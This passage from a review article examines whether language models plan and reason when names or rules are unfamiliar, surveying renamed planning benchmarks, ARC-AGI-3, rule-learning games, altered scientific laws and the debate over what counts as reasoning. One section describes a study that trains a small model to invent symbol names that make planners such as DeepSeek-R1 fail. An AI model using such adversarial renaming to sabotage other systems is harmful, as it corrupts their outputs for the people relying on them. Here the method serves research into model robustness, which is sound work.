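| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |

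Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners when the names were ordinary, and came within three problems of the best planner when the names were random. This contradicts the view that language models can't plan without familiar words. Every model that could solve any problems solved fewer after the renaming, but the better models usually lost a smaller share.

The models could also keep track of very long plans. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A model can't solve a new problem of that length by copying a memorised plan, because a single action with unmet preconditions makes the whole plan invalid.

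### Recognising a domain by its structure

Gemini's reasoning traces are visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether it had identified each domain. With every name replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the rules for pushing boxes around a grid.

| Domain | Identified after renaming | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
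|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

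With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in those it didn't (134, down from 141). If its success with random names depended on recognising the domains, the drop should have been far larger in those it didn't identify. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recalling a domain can't explain most of its success.

This evidence is limited because a model can rely on something it has read without naming it in its trace. The losses are also small compared with the ordinary variation between attempts. Gemini solved four more Transport problems after renaming, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner problems, so a total loss of 14 could be partly chance.

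It is unclear how much recall helps, even when a model recognises the domain. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks. A model that recalls this strategy still has to work out which block to move next, possibly hundreds of times.

Gemini did slightly worse on the renamed problems, even though it used substantially more reasoning tokens on them. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have run out of tokens before finishing some problems. The conventional planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds on the problems they solved, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run.

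### A larger drop on smaller problems

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a much larger effect than Corrêa and colleagues did for Gemini. They replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. It failed more often because more of its actions were badly written or broke the rules, and it never refused to answer.

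The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and the problems needed at most ten actions. Its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of what Gemini could use to work out what the new names meant. Qwen lost 41% of its successes, about the same share as DeepSeek-R1 lost on far harder problems. The two studies don't conflict, because they tested models of very different ability under different limits.

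The samples in this experiment are small. The fall from 67.5% to 40.0% is a difference of only 11 problems, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly. In a separate test, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of renamed ones. That test did not use matched problems, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of renaming, but it shows how much the choice of problems can affect the scores. Debnath and colleagues did not test any frontier models.

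### Difficulty reading or difficulty planning?

How much renaming hurts QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, depends on which new names are used. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the model on the same 300 four-block problems with 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones, depending on the set. This range suggests that renaming does more than take away the help that familiar words provide, because that loss alone should make all the unfamiliar sets about equally hard.

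QwQ did worst when the new words made sense together in some other way, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", and better when they had no obvious connection. This suggests that the related words misled it, as well as failing to help.

When the new names were random strings, however, QwQ recognised the problem as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens, instead of the 15,000 to 20,000 it typically needed with other new names. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld. So problems renamed with random strings may be the easiest for a model to recognise, even though they look like the strictest test. Corrêa and colleagues used only random strings, so their results don't show how Gemini would do with deliberately misleading words.

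Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ represented the actions internally as it reasoned. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which changes with the context. At first, the lists for "attack" in one version and for the equivalent action in another had little in common. They became more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, as if the model were gradually learning what each action did regardless of its name.

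To test whether this helped, the researchers averaged the later representations across the sets of names and inserted them near the start of new attempts. QwQ's accuracy then rose by up to ten percentage points for some sets, though the average gain was smaller. Inserting random numbers in the model's early layers also helped a little, perhaps because it weakened the words' usual meanings. These results support the view that performance drops partly because the model has to overcome those meanings.

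Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models fail. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem could still be solved. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's zero-shot success rate fell from 89% with ordinary names to 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. On a simple task of fetching a key and unlocking a door, the corresponding rates were 83%, 73% and 14%. OpenAI's o4-mini also failed often on that task, although the small model had not been trained against it.

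These cases show that the success rate after renaming depends heavily on how the names are chosen, so a single score can't measure a model's ability to plan without meaningful words. They are worst cases, chosen because they cause failures, so they don't show how a model would handle ordinary unfamiliar names.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each invented name from the rules. It got most of them right, even for the names that had made it fail. When they rewrote the problems using its translations, it planned well again. The model therefore had enough information to understand the problems but had not used it well while planning. GPT-4, by contrast, did badly even when given the translation.

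The experiment shows that DeepSeek-R1's failures were not due to an inability to work out what the symbols meant. It doesn't show that the model can plan without meaningful names, because the translation restored familiar names, along with any plans or habits the model associates with them.

The invented names may also have changed how much the model checked its work. In another task, going to a particular object, DeepSeek-R1 wrote self-corrections such as "wait" an average of 3.9 times per attempt with the most harmful sets of names and 33.6 times with the sets that did little harm.

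### Two planning abilities

A model can also be good at one part of planning and bad at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), using 1,040 questions of eight types and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions ask which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block problem, a model needs the first kind of reasoning to see that the hand can't yet pick up C, and the second to see that every plan must clear C.

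Huang and colleagues compared statistical models of the pattern of right and wrong answers. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The two factors multiply, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. If a language model's second ability exactly matches a question's second difficulty, the second factor is σ(0) = 0.5, and the chance of a correct answer can't exceed 50% however high the first ability is. Versions with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra parameters.

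The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, barely changed. On questions about whether a fact could become true, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% correctly by reasoning and 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce that list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it encoded the problem wrongly or its program missed possible states.

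This division may help explain the uneven results in Corrêa and colleagues' study. Gemini usually solves Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table, which never leads to a dead end, so the strategy requires mostly operational reasoning. In Sokoban, a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, so it is important to know which states can still lead to the goal. With ordinary names, Gemini solved five more Blocksworld problems than Scorpion Maidu but seven fewer Sokoban problems.

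That link is a guess, because Huang and colleagues did not test Gemini or any other proprietary model. They also didn't rename anything, so it remains unknown whether unfamiliar names mainly make it harder to follow individual actions or to see where a sequence of actions can lead.

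## Tasks whose rules are unfamiliar or contradict what the model knows

A renamed planning problem still comes with a complete list of its rules. Other tasks come without stated rules, and ordinary domain knowledge doesn't supply them. A model without useful knowledge of such a task has to learn the rules by acting. A model whose knowledge is wrong for the task also has to detect the error and stop relying on that knowledge. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026, and the results for missing knowledge are much easier to interpret than those for misleading knowledge.

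### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games created by the ARC Prize Foundation. At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In the original prompt, the model was told only that it was playing a game and should win, and how to format its answer. It had to discover what the controls did, which objects mattered and what counted as winning. Each game has several levels. Random moves sometimes solve the first, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

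The designers tried to make acquired knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". They still assume some very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

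The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. For each level that the agent completes, it is

S = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. There is a limit on the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose that people need 20 actions on each of five levels, and that an agent takes 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first three and fails the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or about 20%.

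An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an agent learns, in line with co-founder François Chollet's definition of intelligence. At launch in March 2026, the four frontier models tested scored between 0.10% and 0.50%.

### What the model can carry from one move to the next

Scores rose very quickly after that, but they depend on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in its input.

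| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November models' standard scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, presumably achieved with the adapter.

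GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI. The Decoder explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

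Long reasoning before each move mattered less than the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", about 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. The adapter runs also cost less.

ARC Prize uses a common setup to compare models fairly, which is a good reason to publish the standard scores. The adapter scores are more informative about whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules, because a person playing the game also remembers what happened a few moves ago. The adapter doesn't explain the games to the model, unlike some scaffolds that researchers had designed around particular games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

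GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This is strong evidence that a language model can work out rules it hasn't been told. Smaller models are far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%.

Developers may also have trained newer models on many similar games, which would give them a kind of domain knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the benchmark's colours, although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. The games used for ARC-AGI-3's official scores are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, so a model can't have memorised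 them, but practice on other invented games could still have taught it how to explore.

### What players bring to an unfamiliar game

Prior knowledge helps even in these games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had people think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They compared 144 successful runs by 64 people with 119 successful runs by language models with scaffolds that helped them remember what they had seen or build a working model of the game.

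Players compared the games to ones they already knew in 25.7% of human runs and 21.8% of model runs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model related a game to peg solitaire, and another interpreted a game in terms of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours.

Players understood some mechanisms before they first operated: 4.0% of those that people recognised and 7.3% to 11.3% of those that models recognised, depending on the system. Good guesses therefore account for a small part of what players learned. Players understood most mechanisms only after they had operated, on average 24.4 actions later for models and 90.8 for people.

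Trying things without a hypothesis, just to see what would happen, made up 40.6% of people's information-gathering actions and 10.7% of the models'. Both groups tested specific hypotheses about half the time. The models' records contained 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, and the models later corrected 451 of them. The human recordings contained only 15, of which people corrected 11, but Liu and colleagues point out that models write their beliefs down, which makes their mistakes easier to count.

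All of these runs succeeded, so they can't show how often a familiar comparison leads a player to fail. Such comparisons also rarely hurt players in these games, because the designers wanted newcomers to be able to solve the games. Liu and colleagues recommend new games with mechanisms that contradict what players expect.

### Stealing lunch to get promoted

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and it plays each game five or ten times. It can carry over what it learns only through its records of earlier attempts.

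The table shows results on a common scale across all 20 games. The first four models used OpenCode, a scaffold that lets them review records and run calculations. The two Claude Opus 5 rows show results with simpler scaffolds, which differ in what they keep between attempts.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
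| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, full records of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best human player in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

Opus 5 improved when it kept its records and got slightly worse when it didn't, so its improvement came from experience with the games. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. That comparison favours people, because the human score is the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while each model's score is an average over three trials. Opus 5.5 still had a higher average score than these top students.

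Agents sometimes drew conclusions too quickly. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, the agent in one Opus 5 run concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and went back to the recipes it knew. In another run, the agent wrote itself a rule after a single failure, ruling out many untried combinations, one of which would have worked. Keeping the raw records often worked better than having the model summarise them as lessons, probably because the model can reread the records and revise its conclusions.

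In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, then assigned the rooms one by one until a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. This resembles the NetHack failures, where models broke rules they could state. Here, though, Opus 5 planned ahead on its next attempt and kept rooms free for guests with fewer options.

These results show that current models can learn strange rules by trial and error, but not how much common sense hindered them. The averages combine counterintuitive rules with rules that are merely new, and Li and colleagues did not run the same games with sensible rules for comparison.

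### An unlocked door that stays shut

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison by changing the rules of a small world from the MiniGrid collection. The agent has 24 steps to find a key, get through a locked door and pick up a box in the next room. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent is not told about the change.

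In the control version, these are the only surprises. A second version adds a rule that the working key only unlocks the door, so the agent has to put down the key and operate the door again with empty hands to open it. In a third version, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut.

In one episode with the two-stage door, Claude Haiku 4.5 unlocked the door on its fifteenth step. The next observation described the door as closed but unlocked, and the model spent the rest of the episode trying to walk through it. Everyday knowledge should have helped, since unlocking and opening a real door are separate actions. Haiku may have relied on how doors usually work in grid games, where one action does both.

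The table shows the percentage of episodes each system solved before and after the change of key. Both systems used Haiku 4.5. One predicted the results of its actions from the model's existing knowledge alone, while EvoBelief could also learn rules and keep them for later episodes.

| Version | Existing knowledge only | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.3, then 50.0 | 83.3, then 78.3 |
| Two-stage door | 1.7, then 0.0 | 78.3, then 81.7 |
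| Box needs a shut door and empty hands | 0.0, then 0.0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |

Adding one unexpected rule cut the model's success rate from about half to almost zero. The extra actions also use up some of the 24 steps, which could explain part of the drop. But EvoBelief solved most episodes within the same limit, so an agent that knew the rule usually had enough steps.

EvoBelief's success is weak evidence about whether Haiku itself can overcome a wrong belief, because ordinary code formed the rules, scheduled the experiments and made the plans in these tests. The system stores rules in the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens", and acts on a rule only when evidence from at least two episodes supports it. When a plan was ready, the code replaced Haiku's chosen action with the plan's next step, and Haiku never received the rules. Without deliberate experiments, the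 success rate over the two harder versions fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. The evidence was available to an agent that looked for it, but Haiku did not find it and act on it unaided. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and Wang and colleagues did not run this test with a frontier model.

### Altered laws of nature

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared true and altered versions of the same scientific law. They used 20 classical laws, such as Coulomb's law of electric force, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, too late for the models to have learned them in training. In the main test, a model received four observations from a simulation and had to write a formula that predicted new ones. The researchers warned the model that the simulated world might not follow familiar laws.

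A formula met the looser standard if all its predictions were within a set tolerance, and the strict standard if it also matched the true formula exactly. The table gives success rates averaged from the individual results of nine models.

| Laws | Looser standard, true law | Looser standard, altered law | Strict standard, true law | Strict standard, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 83.5% | 13.7% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
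| Recent | 52.5% | 25.8% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different averages for the strict standard, but they follow the same pattern, falling from 58.6% to zero for classical laws and from 21.3% to 8.9% for recent ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge keeps models from accepting the altered laws. The much larger drop for classical laws fits this explanation, because models know those laws best.

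However, the altered formulas are also more complicated. A pendulum's true period, in seconds, is about 2.006 × √L, where L is its length in metres, and its mass makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues list three changes to this law. The period now depends on mass to the power 0.25, there is a further exponent of 1.2, and length and mass interact. If all three apply together, as seems to be the case, the period is proportional to

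L^0.6 × m^0.3 × (a term combining L and m)

Someone who had never heard of pendulums would also find this formula harder to discover. Even if they knew its form, they would have to determine at least four numbers: the overall scale, the two exponents and the strength of the interaction. Four observations would barely be enough, with none left to check the answer. A strict score of zero is therefore unsurprising, regardless of the model's prior knowledge of pendulums.

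The recent relations have a milder version of the same problem. One gives the temperature in kelvin at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its crystal structure as 533 + 2.4P, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The altered version replaces this straight line with a curve that meets it at both ends of the permitted range, 36 and 124 gigapascals. At 80 gigapascals, the original formula gives 725 kelvin and the altered one about 672. No model could have memorised the original, but a straight line is still easier to find than this curve. The two collections also use different kinds of alteration, so it is risky to attribute the larger drop for classical laws to familiarity.

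### When the model can choose between the formulas

Complexity matters less in another test, where Zhao and colleagues gave the models both formulas, so that they only had to decide which one fitted four observations. On the altered classical laws, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded by the looser standard. Without any observations, Astra had succeeded on 98.3% of the true laws and none of the altered ones. It sensibly chose the familiar law when it had no evidence against it, and switched when it did.

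Weaker models switched much less reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 95.0% of the true classical laws but only 45.0% of the altered ones, and Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 86.7% to 40.0%. This is the study's best evidence that familiar laws mislead some models, because the models didn't have to invent the altered formula. A model that gave little weight to the observations and chose the law it recognised would produce the same pattern.

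When the strongest models failed to discover altered laws, the main reason was too little data. Astra's success on altered classical laws rose from 20.0% to 95.0% by the looser standard when it could choose its own experiments, with no fixed limit on their number. It needed many experiments to benefit. On the altered recent relations, it succeeded 65.3% of the time with eight preset observations but only 30.6% of the time with up to eight that it chose itself. Weaker models often did worse when they had to choose their own experiments. Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 78.3% to 36.7% even on the true classical laws.

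Astra still found the exact formula for only 1.7% of the altered classical laws. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without having the right form. Accurate prediction is the more relevant standard for control, which can succeed with approximate knowledge.

Removing the names would help separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of complexity. Zhao and colleagues could call the pendulum's length and mass *x* and *y* and test the models again on the same altered formula. If the models then did better, the word "pendulum" must have been misleading them, as the names "width" and "depth" did in Ma and colleagues' beam task. If they did equally badly, the formula was too hard to find from four observations.

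## Whether competent control is evidence of reasoning

GPT-6 Astra gave up a familiar scientific law when four observations contradicted it. Some researchers would call that reasoning, while others would first ask how much science its training data included. Both groups mostly accept the same experimental results but disagree about what reasoning requires. A model's success at controlling an office's heating may therefore be good evidence of reasoning to one researcher and almost none to another.

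### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist whose group created the PlanBench problems. His argument in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict text, so it rebuilds likely answers word by word from what it has read. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval".
2. Reasoning takes more than a plausible answer. A planner has to assemble its knowledge into a plan that works, and a lucky shortcut doesn't count unless the planner can establish that it is correct.
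3. GPT-4's success at planning collapsed when his group changed the names in the problems, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.
4. Models are also poor judges of their own answers. In two studies by his group, self-checking made results worse, because the models rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones.
5. Therefore, language models supply candidate answers, and something else has to check them.

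Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, used this conclusion to design a framework in which a model proposes plans and outside programs check them.

Kambhampati argues that models often appear to plan because the parts of the task hardly interact, or because a person or simulator does the checking. This can explain many successful controllers. In the simulated office, GPT-4 could set each room's heating from that room's temperature alone. PromptPO ran ten programs in a simulator and kept the best. Insulin dosing fits his account less well, because each dose interacts with later meals and doses. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored slightly higher than OpenAPS, although the pump software checked only whether the model's commands were within the limits.

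Gemini 3.1 Pro has since nearly matched the best conventional planner on renamed problems, which counts against this view. Kambhampati chose this test himself, so the result is strong evidence against applying his 2024 conclusion to current models. His group had already begun to revise that conclusion later in 2024, in a study of o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues titled one section of the study "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". They applied the retrieval account to "standard" language models and treated o1 as a different kind of system, though they could only speculate about how it worked.

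The case for outside checkers has held up better. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. On tasks that benefit from step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from their errors two to three times as often. But on one of these tests, VisualPuzzles, they recovered only 23.0% of the time, and on LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

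### Procedures learned from text

A model can recall a method without having seen the answer to the problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the training data. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model that retrieves an answer should depend heavily on the few documents that contain it.
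2. A model that applies a general method should depend a little on each of many documents that show the method, and on much the same documents whatever the numbers in the question.
3. When two models solved simple mathematical problems, they depended on documents that showed the method far more than on documents that contained the answer.
4. Therefore, models can reason by applying procedures they have learned from text.

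The two models came from the company Cohere and had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. Ruis and colleagues wanted to know how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to each answer. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether its answer becomes less likely, but nobody could afford to do this millions of times. They estimated the effect with an influence function instead:

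I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error in predicting document *x*. The matrix H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

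Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but in less influential documents. For questions about finding the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or code for it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger.

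This is good evidence that the models used general methods on these problems, but the problems were very simple. Ruis and colleagues could search only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential documents that contain the answers. They also left out the later fine-tuning, and some of the similarity between questions seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps. They describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". It would count against their conclusion if a search of the full data found the answers among the most influential documents. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers related support. It reports that models trained first on abstract procedures learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics afterwards.

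This view plausibly explains GPT-4's success at heating an office. The model had probably read many descriptions of proportional control, and it applied the method to a building it had never seen. Such a controller should do well where the method fits and badly where another is needed, as when Opus kept ordering insulin through a leaking infusion set. On this view, knowledge and reasoning are not entirely separate explanations, because the model recalls the method and works out how to apply it. But mathematical questions usually make clear which method to use, while a controller may have to work that out, and Ruis and colleagues did not study that step.

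### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence lies behind the ARC benchmarks, separates being good at a task from being able to learn it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, apply the distinction to current models. Their position amounts to this:

1. A system can be good at a task because it learns quickly, or because earlier knowledge and practice prepared it.
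2. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills.
3. AI systems reliably master tasks when their training data cover the subject well and the task provides a result that software can check.
4. Therefore, a high score on such a task shows skill and leaves open how intelligent the system is.

More computation can also raise a score. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while a version of Gemini 3 built for longer reasoning used 138,000. Software that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

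Chollet and colleagues also claimed in January 2026 that the reasoning of AI systems remained tied to what they knew in a way that human reasoning is not, though they allowed that the systems could adapt to tasks somewhat outside their knowledge. This is a factual claim, so unlike a definition it can be tested. A model that learned thoroughly unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do would count against it. GPT-6 Astra has since learned ARC-AGI-3's games that quickly, which counts against the claim unless its developers had trained it on many similar games.

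By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a zero-shot controller's first score is weaker evidence than its later improvement. Opus's improvement in insulin control over a week is therefore better evidence than its small lead over OpenAPS, which could come from medical knowledge it already had. A full assessment would also need to compare how quickly Opus learned about the patients with how quickly a person or an ordinary adaptive program did.

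### Reliable success on new problems

A functional view defines reasoning by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it:

1. To reason is to solve new problems with many dependent steps reliably.
2. A system that had only memorised answers would fail on a wide range of fresh, difficult problems.
3. The best models solve many such problems, and software confirms the solutions.
4. Therefore, they reason.

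Corrêa and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that strong performance across varied planning problems "signals genuine reasoning ability", though they don't adopt the definition itself. One attraction of the definition is that it treats people and machines alike. Many people might not meet Kambhampati's demand that a planner establish that its plan is correct. Some of the people his group tested failed even on ordinary PlanBench problems.

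Simple controllers are a problem for the functional view. A proportional thermostat works in new buildings and OpenAPS works for new patients, so either these programs reason, or reasoning requires success on many different kinds of problem. The second answer is more sensible, but it makes a single control experiment weak evidence, however high the score. GPT-4's ability to manage traffic, heat an office and plan a robot's path without training for any of these tasks is better evidence than its result on any one of them.

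If a model often failed after small changes to a problem, that would count against the claim that it reasons in this sense. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with invented names is one example. But the definition doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, or how different a problem must be to count as new.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length stop being reliable once a puzzle grows beyond a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles:

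- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
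- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Claude nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail with eight (255 moves). It failed River Crossing with only three pairs (11 moves). As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

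*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, appeared within days. One of its objections was clearly right. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but these puzzles have no solution. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

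Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the eight-disk solution needs 2,550 tokens (10 × 255) and the 12-disk solution needs 40,950, both within the limit of 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures began well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early, citing an output that included a statement to that effect. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, so most of these failures were mistakes rather than shortened answers.

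Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the models usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. They evidently had access to the method, but writing the program is a standard exercise, so they could have recalled it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, the model struggled from about eight disks. It solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

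### Small errors in long solutions

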